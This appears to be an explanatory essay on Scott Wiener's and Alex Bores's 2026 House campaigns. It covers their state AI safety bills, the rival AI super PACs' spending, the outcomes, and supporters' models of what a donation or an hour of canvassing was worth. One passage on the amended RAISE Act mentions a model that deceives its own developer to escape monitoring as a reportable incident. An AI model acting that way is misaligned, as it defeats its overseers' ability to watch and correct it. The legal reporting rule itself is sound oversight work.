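# Scott Wiener's and Alex Bores's 2026 campaigns for Congress as a route to AI safety impact

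## Two state legislators, their AI bills and the seats they sought

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores are Democratic state legislators who ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026, Wiener in California's 11th district (CA-11, which covers most of San Francisco) and Bores in New York's 12th (NY-12, in Manhattan). Both had written state bills on AI safety, meaning the prevention of severe harm from advanced AI, including mass-casualty misuse and loss of human control. Very few American legislators had tried to pass such a bill, and fewer had got one through both houses of a legislature. People who worry about AI therefore gave money and time to the two campaigns, hoping that the men would do in Congress what they had done in their state legislatures. How reasonable that hope was depends first on their record, which consists mostly of legal text.

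### Wiener's two California bills

Wiener represents San Francisco in the California Senate, where AI is a small part of his work. He is better known for housing laws such as SB 79 (2025), which makes it easier to build homes near public transport. His first AI safety bill, SB 1047, passed both houses in late August 2024.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, along with versions fine-tuned (trained further) for more than $10 million. Before training began, a developer needed cybersecurity against theft of the model, the ability to shut down the model and every copy under its control, and a written safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could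 cause a "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person. It also included other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

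Much of the rest of the bill dealt with enforcement. An outside auditor would check each developer every year from 2026, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies would not be allowed to silence or punish employees who raised concerns with the state. Operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

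Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after heavy opposition from technology companies and a public request for a veto from Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker whose seat Wiener would later seek. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he allowed that a California-only law might be warranted while Congress did nothing. But he objected that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as harmful, while the bill put strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large one.

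Newsom then convened a group of academics to advise on the subject, and Wiener wrote a second bill that drew on their report. Newsom signed it as SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation" in the announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which is fair but understates the difference.

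SB 53 is a transparency law. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in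 imminent danger, and may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

The second bill dropped SB 1047's release ban, shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and checks on computing customers. It kept the compute threshold, which is odd given the veto message, and replaced the cost test with a revenue test. So the duties in SB 1047 seem to have been a bigger obstacle than its criteria for which models to cover.

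The California Legislature's *SB 53* does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. However, a company can write such a rule into its own framework, and a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This gives the state limited influence over conduct as well as paperwork, since the maximum fine per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the penalty clause applies to.

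### The RAISE Act and how it reached a vote

Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former software engineer, made AI safety his first priority after the veto of SB 1047. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. His other work is similarly technocratic; for instance, he co-sponsored a land value tax pilot.

The version of the bill that both houses passed in June 2025 fell somewhere between Wiener's two bills. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and disclose safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical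 harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill had no rules on audits, shutdowns or whistleblowers. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, Bores described it as largely a copy of voluntary commitments that big technology companies had made under President Biden and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

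Supporters of Bores's run for Congress emphasize how RAISE got through the legislature. In Albany, a bill reaches the floor only if the Speaker of the Assembly and the majority leader of the Senate put it there, so a bill with enough votes to pass may never get a vote. Technology companies were lobbying hard against RAISE and implied they would spend money against legislators who helped it. Supporters say that Bores had built up enough goodwill with the leadership to get a few difficult bills to a vote, and that he used it on this one. He also answered hostile questions on the floor with a command of detail that sponsors of AI bills often lack. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June.

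This account comes from people who were asking others to donate to Bores, and what he said to the Speaker is not on the public record. The parts that outsiders can check are consistent with the available evidence. Within a week of the vote, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) warned that RAISE and other bills would "squander" the state's position as a leader in AI. In November, Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms and trade groups were still lobbying against RAISE. Some of the credit belongs to Gounardes, who carried the bill in the Senate. Still, Bores won the vote on an AI safety bill against well-funded opposition. That is better evidence of how he would behave in Congress than a campaign promise, though a new House member has much less political capital.

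### What the governor changed

The lobbying then moved to Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until about the end of the year to act. To answer the charge that the bill was unworkable, its sponsors pointed to Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, which had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Gounardes (2025) joined Bores in arguing that these companies had shown they could work under such rules. The argument had limited effect. Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with the wording of SB 53, nearly verbatim, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). For a while neither side would compromise.

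Hochul signed the June text of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it in the new year, a common New York device called a chapter amendment. In her approval message, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) dates her signature on the amendment to 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the June provisions with new ones that take effect on 1 January 2027.

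| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for the main duties | $100 million training cost | $500 million revenue | $100 million spent on training | $500 million revenue |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yearly | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
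| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The release ban was the largest loss. The switch from training cost to revenue matters too because, as City & State New York pointed out, an AI company can raise billions from investors while earning little, and Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenues. A smaller change concerns the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The June text made theft reportable if it gave clear evidence of increased danger, while the final version counts it only if death or injury results, as in California. The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline, but it applies to a narrower set of events. The main exception, which counts even if no one is hurt, is a model that deceives its own developer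 to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The sponsors did get some things that California lacks. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when a developer has good reason to believe one has happened. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, where the Californian wording is "approaches". The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements without a new bill. This may prove to be the most valuable thing the sponsors won, though it depends on who runs the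 office.

Bores said the deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Tech:NYC (2025), which had fought the June bill, also welcomed the final one, calling it "a positive step" because it largely matched California's law. Its change of tone is a fair indication of how much the sponsors gave up.

Both state laws also face federal opposition. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed New York's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Full preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, would take an act of Congress. As a House member, either man could vote on whether to preempt his own law.

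### The seats and the rules for winning them

Bores announced his campaign on 20 October 2025 and Wiener followed on 22 October. Bores's district, NY-12, was an open seat because the long-serving Democrat Jerry Nadler was retiring, and it drew a crowded field. Wiener took a bigger risk in San Francisco, because Pelosi had not yet said whether she would run again and his chances against her looked poor even to his admirers. Waiting was also risky, because Saikat Chakrabarti, a left-wing activist rich enough to pay for his own campaign, was already running and could have collected endorsements in the meantime. Wiener had already raised $1 million through an exploratory committee, the stage before a formal candidacy. Pelosi announced her retirement about two weeks after he entered the race.

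The two states choose their House members differently. In New York, only registered Democrats can vote in the Democratic primary, and the candidate with the most votes wins without a runoff. In a crowded field, a candidate could therefore win with well under half the vote. NY-12 is so heavily Democratic that the nominee is all but certain to win in November, which made the June primary the decisive contest. In California's top-two primary, all candidates share one ballot in June, whatever their party, and the first two advance to November even if both are Democrats. Republicans and independents can then choose between them, which Wiener's supporters expected to help him against an opponent to his left.

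In both races, federal law allowed one person to give a candidate's campaign at most $3,500 per election in 2026. The primary and the general election count separately, so the total was $7,000, but a candidate who loses the primary must return any money given for the general. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give, and larger gifts are publicly disclosed under the donor's name.

No such cap applies to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Matching $1 million from a super PAC would take about 286 people, each giving the maximum for a primary. The campaign controls how it spends their money but has no say over a super PAC's advertisements, whether they support or oppose the candidate. Bores faced hostile super PAC advertising early. The Tech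 Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that backed RAISE, described him as the first named target of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light national regulation of AI. The network's backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, and Wiener won his seat in November against Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor endorsed by Pelosi, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

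## Super PAC spending in the two races and their results

### Leading the Future and its first target

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, two months before Bores and Wiener announced their campaigns. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz; and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. By spring 2026 it claimed to have raised $125 million but had disclosed only $50 million, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. It spends through affiliated super PACs and uses Think Big for Democratic races.

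Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the network's stated mission is to fight policies that slow innovation, delay the benefits of AI or help China reach "global AI superiority", and to fight the people who support those policies. The network wants Congress to set one national standard in place of separate state laws, and its spokesperson told The New Republic for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong".

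There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, because a company that offers the same model in fifty states would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. But Congress has not passed one, so blocking the state laws first would leave frontier developers with hardly any binding safety rules. Public First Action, the network's main opponent, also wants a federal law, and objects only to overriding state laws before the federal law is strong enough to replace them. The two sides' stated positions are fairly close, so it is strange that they spent so much fighting over one House primary.

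The network announced plans to oppose Bores in November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Bores says its donors pledged $10 million to stop him. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), the network opposed his original bill and accepted the amended one, but still called his views extreme.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million attacking Bores when Public First Action's Democratic arm put its first $450,000 into the race in February 2026. These dates do not support the network's claim that Anthropic and its allies started the spending war. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, makes a better case for blaming Anthropic. In Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), he says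 the fight might never have happened if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws.

### An underdog's loss as a warning

Critics usually say that a fund this large targeted a two-term state legislator to deter other politicians. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, a post written by a Bores supporter two months before the primary, argues that Leading the Future did not much care whether its ads lowered his chances. According to the post, the network chose a candidate who would probably lose anyway and attacked him loudly enough for reporters to notice. If he then lost, other politicians could not tell whether the ads had beaten him, and the network could take the credit. The ads could therefore be worth the money for their effect on politicians in Washington even if they swayed no voters in Manhattan.

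If this is right, a few hundred votes could matter a great deal. The post's author expected legislators to draw a very different lesson from a 1 percent win than from a 1 percent loss, even though both results would show almost the same thing about how well the ads work.

The model for the strategy is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake opposed Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate race, which she lost, and according to the post, her example scared Congress away from regulating crypto. When Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat later that year, Fairshake claimed credit for that result too. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that Fairshake also gives small sums to candidates who are sure to win, which lets it boast of a success rate above 90 percent. In 2026 its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the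 18 competitive ones. Brown returned to the Senate that November despite $64 million in crypto industry spending on the race. Fairshake's influence in Congress came from its reputation, which well exceeded its actual power over elections.

Leading the Future does not describe its strategy this way, and most of the people who do were working for Bores or raising money for him. Kovacevich, who is an exception, thinks such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He thinks Public First Action was sending a signal of its own, that legislators who lead on AI safety can count on its help.

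There is less evidence that the warning worked. According to the post, its author's friends in Washington said that members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions. This is hearsay, though people rarely give that kind of advice on the record. One reader objected that the theory requires politicians to keep misjudging the ads when they have every reason to judge them correctly. That is a fair point, but a politician who judges the ads correctly may still want to avoid them, because attack ads are unpleasant and giving up on AI safety loses few votes.

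### What the ads were about and who paid for them

Little of the advertising against Bores concerned AI policy. An early ad criticised the RAISE Act as part of a "patchwork" of state laws, according to WYSU (2026). By January Think Big had switched to attacking his old job at Palantir, although its own network takes money from a founder of that company. Palantir's work for immigration enforcement is unpopular with Democrats, and Bores says he quit over it. City & State (2026) reported that he sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of false statements, and that Think Big kept the ad running.

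By June the ads focused on corporate influence. Fortune (2026) counted three commercials about Bores among the five in a single break during one televised debate. In the first, Think Big described him as "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him, and in one of them a robotic voice played the super PAC trying to destroy him.

Bores responded to the attacks by making them his main subject. The supporter who wrote the *Update* had expected him to say little about AI because few voters were thinking about it, but after November AI was arguably his leading issue. He presented the race as a choice between regulating the powerful and leaving them alone.

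Bores's allies had much more money than his attackers in the end. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads Public First Action, a nonprofit with three allied super PACs. One of them, Jobs and Democracy, campaigned for Bores. Two separate groups, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, also bought ads for him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million. The table combines February figures from Bloomberg Government, early June figures from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and final totals from Federal Election Commission data.

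| | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million |
| Final | $8.15 million | $19.26 million |

About 70 percent of the money for Bores therefore arrived in roughly the last three weeks, when voters in the district were already seeing many ads.

Bores's rivals repeated the charge that he was Anthropic's candidate. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, after the primary, but it says neither gift can be used to influence an election. For months neither the company nor the group mentioned this condition, and it became public only when Transformer asked whether the first gift was legal for a government contractor.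 The mistaken belief that Anthropic was paying for campaign ads probably helped Public First Action, because it made the group look like a match for Leading the Future.

Anthropic's employees were under no such restriction. Transformer lists $3.15 million from them to the Public First super PAC, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. One researcher gave Dream NYC $790,000. Employees also gave $263,000 directly to Bores's campaign. OpenAI's employees had given him $57,500 by early June, while their company's president was paying for the ads against him. A restricted gift can also free up a group's other money for elections by covering its other costs. Schlossberg's version was exaggerated, but voters who disliked tech money had some reason to be uneasy about both sides.

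### Bores's defeat and the claim that the attacks backfired

Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won the primary with 39.1 percent to Bores's 35 percent, and Schlossberg came a distant third. These shares and the final spending totals come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarises reporting by The Verge. The Information put the margin at about 5,000 votes.

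Published totals for the AI spending vary with the groups they include. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted $21.3 million from the two main networks, more than two-fifths of what they spent on all primaries that year. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gave similar estimates of roughly $13 million from Public First and $8 million from Leading the Future. Bores's other allies spent about $6 million more.

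Bores's supporters say the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Low early polls are weak evidence for this, because a state legislator in a crowded field starts out unknown and Bores was going to campaign for eight months whatever his opponents did.

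The forecasts are more persuasive, because a forecaster in October could already allow for that. The *Update* gives its author's estimate of Bores's chances as 20 percent in October and 30 percent in April, when prediction markets agreed. By June the markets had him at 41 percent, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. The polls also tightened. A March poll for Public First put him a point ahead of Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, and an Emerson College poll in May showed the two about even.

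Much of the early rise in Bores's forecast came before the heavy spending on his side. In the spring, Public First Action's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million of spending nationwide. But Bores had press coverage that first-time House candidates almost never get. The New York Times and Wired wrote about the billionaires trying to stop him, and Ezra Klein's podcast discussed his AI policies. The *Update*, written by someone who wanted Bores to win, attributes the higher forecast to many small changes, only one of which was the coverage.

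The attack ads could have lost Bores votes while the reaction to them won him more. Larsen said he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates, and Carson's group exists to counter Leading the Future. Most of the $19 million for Bores would probably not have been spent if nobody had attacked him. So the attacks may have backfired overall even if the ads worked on the people who watched them.

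The attacks may well have worked on some voters. Bores's rivals repeated the line about Anthropic in debate after debate, which suggests they thought it was hurting him. The New Republic expected his time at Palantir to put off some voters, and the attack he tried hardest to stop was about his work there.

Lasher's endorsements, funding and local base are enough to explain his win. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him, as did Governor Hochul and former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Lasher's Assembly district was on the Upper West Side, Nadler's old base, while Bores represented part of the East Side. In April the *Update* gave Lasher a 55 percent chance of winning. Most likely, the attacks and the response to them left Bores somewhat better off, and he lost to a stronger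 local candidate.

The result was also a poor warning against supporting AI regulation, because Lasher had supported the RAISE Act himself. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". Leading the Future did not celebrate the loss. When Axios asked about it, co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who favour a national framework. This restraint is surprising if the group's whole plan was to take credit for the result.

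### Wiener's race

Although Wiener's SB 1047 was stricter than anything Bores wrote, Transformer lists no spending by Leading the Future in CA-11. The network has not explained this. One possible reason, based on the deterrence theory, is that Wiener was the favourite, and a super PAC looks weak if it spends millions against a candidate who then wins. The experience with Bores may also have discouraged the network from a second, similar fight.

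In the June primary Wiener took 41 percent and Connie Chan 30 percent, according to Gazetteer SF's *Connie Chan is in the driver's seat*. Saikat Chakrabarti came third and was eliminated after a $10 million campaign. Chan thought Pelosi's endorsement had made the difference for her, since some voters she met in April and May had believed Pelosi was still on the ballot, but the endorsement was not enough in November. Wiener led in the polls throughout, according to KQED's election-night report, *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). In the first count, with 29 percent of the votes in, he led 57 to 43, according to Gilman and Zhou's *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race* (2026).

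Wiener also had far more money behind him. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found at least $18 million in spending to support Wiener and $5 million to support Chan. The two campaigns had equal amounts of cash left in mid-October, according to Mission Local's *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (2026), so any spending advantage in the final weeks had to come mostly from outside groups.

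The AI-linked part of this spending is harder to see than in New York because the largest sum went through another group. Transformer's tracker records $3.5 million from Public First Action to Abundant Future, a group that backed Wiener, but leaves it out of the state's total because it was indirect. Most of it seems to be the $3 million gift reported three weeks before the election in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic's employees gave Wiener's campaign another $202,000. Together, the $3.5 million and the employees' gifts make up about a fifth of the $18 million. The true share could be higher because this count leaves out gifts from technology investors and from employees of other AI companies. The tracker lists no AI money for Chan.

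AI came up often in the campaign, mostly as a question of trust. Both candidates wanted to rein in the industry. *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026) reports that at an October debate Wiener called himself the "only candidate" who had actually regulated it, while Chan asked how voters could trust someone supported by millions of dollars from AI-backed groups. Canvassers had to learn how to answer voters' questions about AI, according to *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026). Wiener drew criticism in August for a chatbot that parodied Chan, and he withdrew it. Still, there is little sign that AI, or AI money, decided the race. Wiener led both before and after AI money became an issue, and he was much better known, as a state senator with a long record on housing and LGBTQ+ rights.

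### How much voters cared about AI

Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, but they may not vote on the issue. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and in a June 2025 poll, 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. But when Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked only 29th, though it had gained more in importance than any other issue. Kovacevich cited this kind of indifference as one reason the super PACs got so little for their money.

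By the autumn, data centers were the main issue moving votes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger about them with helping Democrats win control of Congress. This is only partly good news for AI safety, because a voter angry about a data center may be worried about electricity bills, and a candidate can win that vote without having any view on mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control.

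The change in mood made the industry's threat less frightening. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by then and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed lost anyway. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race in June after campaigning openly against AI super PAC money.

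Bores's defeat does not seem to have deterred donors on his side either. A week after the primary, Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group's organisers attributed the surge to anger at the attacks on candidates like Bores. They had an interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with their explanation.

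## How much a donation or an hour of canvassing could change the result

The super PACs spent millions, while most supporters could give at most $3,500 per election and perhaps some free weekends. Whether that was worth giving depends on its counterfactual impact, meaning how much it changed the outcome. In almost every House race, one donor doesn't change who wins, because a few extra votes matter only if the result is extremely close. The argument for giving is that even a tiny chance of deciding a House seat may be worth more than $3,500. Several Bores supporters tried to estimate that chance.

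### Neyman's model of the Bores race

Eric Neyman, author of *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, published his first estimate on 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his candidacy. He multiplied the number of votes a donation could gain by the chance that those votes would change the winner.

He assumed that a typical primary campaign gains one more voter for every extra $100 it spends on advertising, though he admitted that he had no good source for that figure. He tripled it to $300 for NY-12, where rich residents fund campaigns generously and television time is expensive.

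He first made a crude estimate of the chance of a close loss by assuming that every winning margin between 0 and 30 points is equally likely. The margin would then be under one point 1 time in 30. With three main candidates, Bores has a two in three chance of being in the top two, and an even chance of being the loser in a close finish. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 90 chance that Bores loses by under a point. A slightly better simulation put that chance at 1.45 percent. With about 90,000 votes expected, this implied a 1.6 percent chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.

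So $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point. Neyman then counted launch-day money as 2.5 times as valuable, because a big first-day total impresses endorsers, and took off 10 percent in case the donations provoked the super PAC. That brought the price down to about $85,000 per point. The same sum run forwards shows where the effect comes from:

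- $85,000 ÷ $300 ≈ 283 votes
- 283 ÷ 1,000 × 1.6 ≈ 0.45 points
- 0.45 × 2.5 × 0.9 ≈ 1 point

A single gift of $3,500 would therefore have had about a 1 in 2,400 chance of electing Bores. Most of that chance came from the launch-day bonus, which is based on a guess about how politicians and unions react to a press release.

### Early money as a signal

The bonus for early money is sensible because unions and elected officials don't want to waste an endorsement on a candidate who cannot win. They look for signs of strength, and eight months before a vote, money is one of the few available. A large fundraising total can also persuade potential rivals not to run. Political operatives told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He used a figure near the low end because operatives have an incentive to make donors hurry.

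Bores raised $1.2 million in his first 24 hours, according to 314 Action's *Alex Bores*, a page from a group that has backed him since 2022. Erik Bottcher, a city council member, had already raised $683,241 in a day, according to PoliticsNY's *Bottcher raises $683k in first 24 hours after announcing potential Congressional bid* (2025). It is hard to tell how much the early money helped Bores. His odds on the prediction market Kalshi jumped from 8 to 44 percent, fell to 6 percent by 22 October and had recovered only to 12.5 percent by 10 November. The jump means little because Kalshi had just added him, and his later odds don't show a lasting boost.

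Endorsers may also have noticed where the money came from. City & State New York (2026) found that almost half came from California addresses, including 17 percent from Berkeley, slightly more than from all of Manhattan. A total like that shows that a candidate can pay for a campaign, but it is little evidence of support in the district.

Still, a small group could greatly increase a first-day total, because so few people give the maximum. Tom Smith, a volunteer for Bores, reports in *Gears for political races* (2026) that the median open-seat House candidate with substantial funds has only 28 donors who give the full $7,000. A hundred such donors on the first day would together have given more than Bottcher's total. Very rich donors cannot make up for a shortage of maximum donors, since they face the same cap. The second $3,500 was also unusually cheap for Bores's donors, because it counted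 towards the launch total but the campaign had to return it if he lost the primary.

### Dickens's check of the numbers

Dickens (2025) rebuilt Neyman's model the following month in *Epistemic Spot Check*, replacing most of its single numbers with ranges. He kept the model's structure, so his version tests the inputs more than the reasoning. He estimated a 50% chance that one point would cost between $36,000 and $380,000, for money given in 2025 but after launch day. On the same basis, Neyman's range would have been about $49,000 to $210,000.

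The cost per vote was by far the largest source of uncertainty. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research and found an estimate of $145 per vote from congressional elections between 1990 and 2000. He also found a randomised trial of campaign mail that gained one vote for every 12 households, which would make votes implausibly cheap. He thought Neyman's estimate of $300 was about right, but his range was so wide that its upper quartile was ten times its lower one. He thought another five to ten hours of work could narrow the range, which is very little effort compared with the sums people were giving based on the estimate.

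Dickens also suspected that the 10 percent discount for provoking the super PAC was too low, though he wrongly believed that super PACs may not advertise for or against a named candidate. Neyman had reasoned that Leading the Future would probably attack Bores whatever he raised. He thought an extra $1 million for Bores might draw another $300,000 in attacks, with a small chance of bringing the network into a race it would otherwise have skipped, where it would spend about $2 million. The network actually spent about four times that much. Nobody knows how much of that spending the donations provoked, since the RAISE Act had already made Bores a natural target. The model also left out the opposite effect, in which the attacks brought in more than twice as much money on Bores's side.

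### Why late money bought less

By April 2026 Neyman thought Bores's chance of winning had risen from 20 to 30 percent, but that a donation would help only about a quarter as much as in October. According to the *Update*, a $3,500 donation gains Bores about five votes, down from about 12, and raises his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points.

Much of the drop happened because donations stopped being a useful signal to endorsers. In December Neyman warned that money given after the new year would be almost two times less effective, because nobody outside the campaign would see January's donations until April. The quarter ending on 31 March was the last whose total could do much to sway endorsers. After that, a donor's second $3,500 was nearly useless, because Bores could spend it only on the general election, which any Democrat would win.

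Two other changes partly offset each other. The race had stayed close, which made each vote about 1.5 times as valuable. But the campaign and the outside groups had all spent more than Neyman expected, so voters had already seen many ads and one more would have less effect. He cut the value of a donation by a factor of about 2.5, both for this reason and because he now thought campaign spending was slightly less effective in general.

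In June, shortly before the vote, Smith estimated a cost per vote close to Neyman's but a much higher value for each vote.

| | Neyman, launch day | Neyman, April | Smith, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes bought by $3,500 of campaigning | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Votes needed for one point of win probability | 625 | Just under 500 | 250 |
| Price of one point | $85,000, with the launch bonus | Just under $350,000 | About $220,000 |

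Smith also says that about 2 percent of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer. This base rate is useful for people who assume that elections are never that close, but it is too high for NY-12, whose primary has far more voters than many others. By his own estimate that 250 votes change the chance of winning by one percentage point, 100 votes had about a 0.4 percent chance of changing the result there. People who knew more about politics told him that the details of a race are a better guide than the base rate, and they seem to be right.

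### An hour on a street corner

Bores's volunteers mostly canvassed on the street, because Manhattan's apartment buildings make it hard to knock on doors. In *Gears for political races*, Smith estimates that a good canvasser gained a third of a vote per hour and a weaker one gained a tenth. He started from about three meaningful conversations an hour and valued each at 0.1 votes, after allowing for people who would not vote or were only being polite. The canvassers he asked said they persuaded about one voter an hour. In April, Neyman guessed 5 to 10 hours per vote, but called his guess "pretty uninformed".

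At these rates, $3,500 in June did as much as 12 hours of good canvassing or 40 hours of weak canvassing. Smith ranks donations above canvassing for most people. But by his own numbers, a good canvasser who could earn less than about $290 an hour did more that month by canvassing than by working and donating the pay. Canvassing also leaves no public record, whereas a donation does and can lose someone a federal job. Neyman thought talking to people one already knew in the district was better still, at perhaps one vote per hour. One reader of Smith's post sent 20 messages inviting friends to canvass. Seven came and brought three more, and some of them canvassed for longer than the reader, who did 40 hours.

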